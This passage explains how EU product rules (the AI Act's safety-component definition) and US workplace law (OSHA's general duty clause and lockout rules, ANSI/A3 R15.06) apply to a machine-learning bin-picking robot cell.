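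The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance does not qualify, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever its maker intended.

These provisions could lead to different results for the learned picker. Its purpose is automation, but without a speed cap, a malfunction could send a carton over the fence. With the cap, the integrator can argue that no failure of the network would endanger the packer. A good guard therefore makes the cell safer and strengthens the case that the picker is not a safety component. The warning camera's status is less clear because its purpose is to prevent harm, even though it earns no credit in the German scheme for assistance functions.

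### How American workplaces differ

The United States has no equivalent of the CE marking for robot cells, and the main legal duty falls on the employer. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.

OSHA enforces this duty but has no binding standard specifically for robots, and the chapter on robot safety in its manual is guidance. Employers who use robots must still follow some of its general rules, including those on guarding machines and locking off power during servicing. The rule on locking off power exempts minor, routine servicing during production if other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing a jam at the bin may qualify, depending on how the employer does it.

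Most of the technical detail comes from ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. The standard is voluntary, so an employer does not break the law merely by departing from it. However, to enforce the general duty clause, OSHA must show that the industry or the employer recognised the hazard and that a feasible way to reduce it existed. A published standard is useful evidence of both. Buyers can also make the standard binding on an integrator by writing it into the purchase contract.

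All three versions of the bin-picking cell come under the same duty. It has no equivalent of Part A of the European annex, so a safety monitor does not need an outside examiner merely because engineers trained it on data. An employer could hardly deny that a moving arm is a recognised hazard, whatever controls it. OSHA might find it harder to show that the industry had recognised a fault specific to learned systems, such as a detector that misses forearms in sleeves, because the voluntary standards contain much less about such faults than about gates and switches.

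The American duty continues for as long as people work near the robot. If a supplier retrains the network and the arm begins to throw cartons, the employer must respond, without first deciding whether the update was a substantial modification. European employers also have duties during use, but the manufacturer must have assessed the machine and compiled technical documentation before selling it. An American employer has no general obligation to send OSHA such a file before using the robot, and an inspector might not ask for one until after a complaint or an injury.
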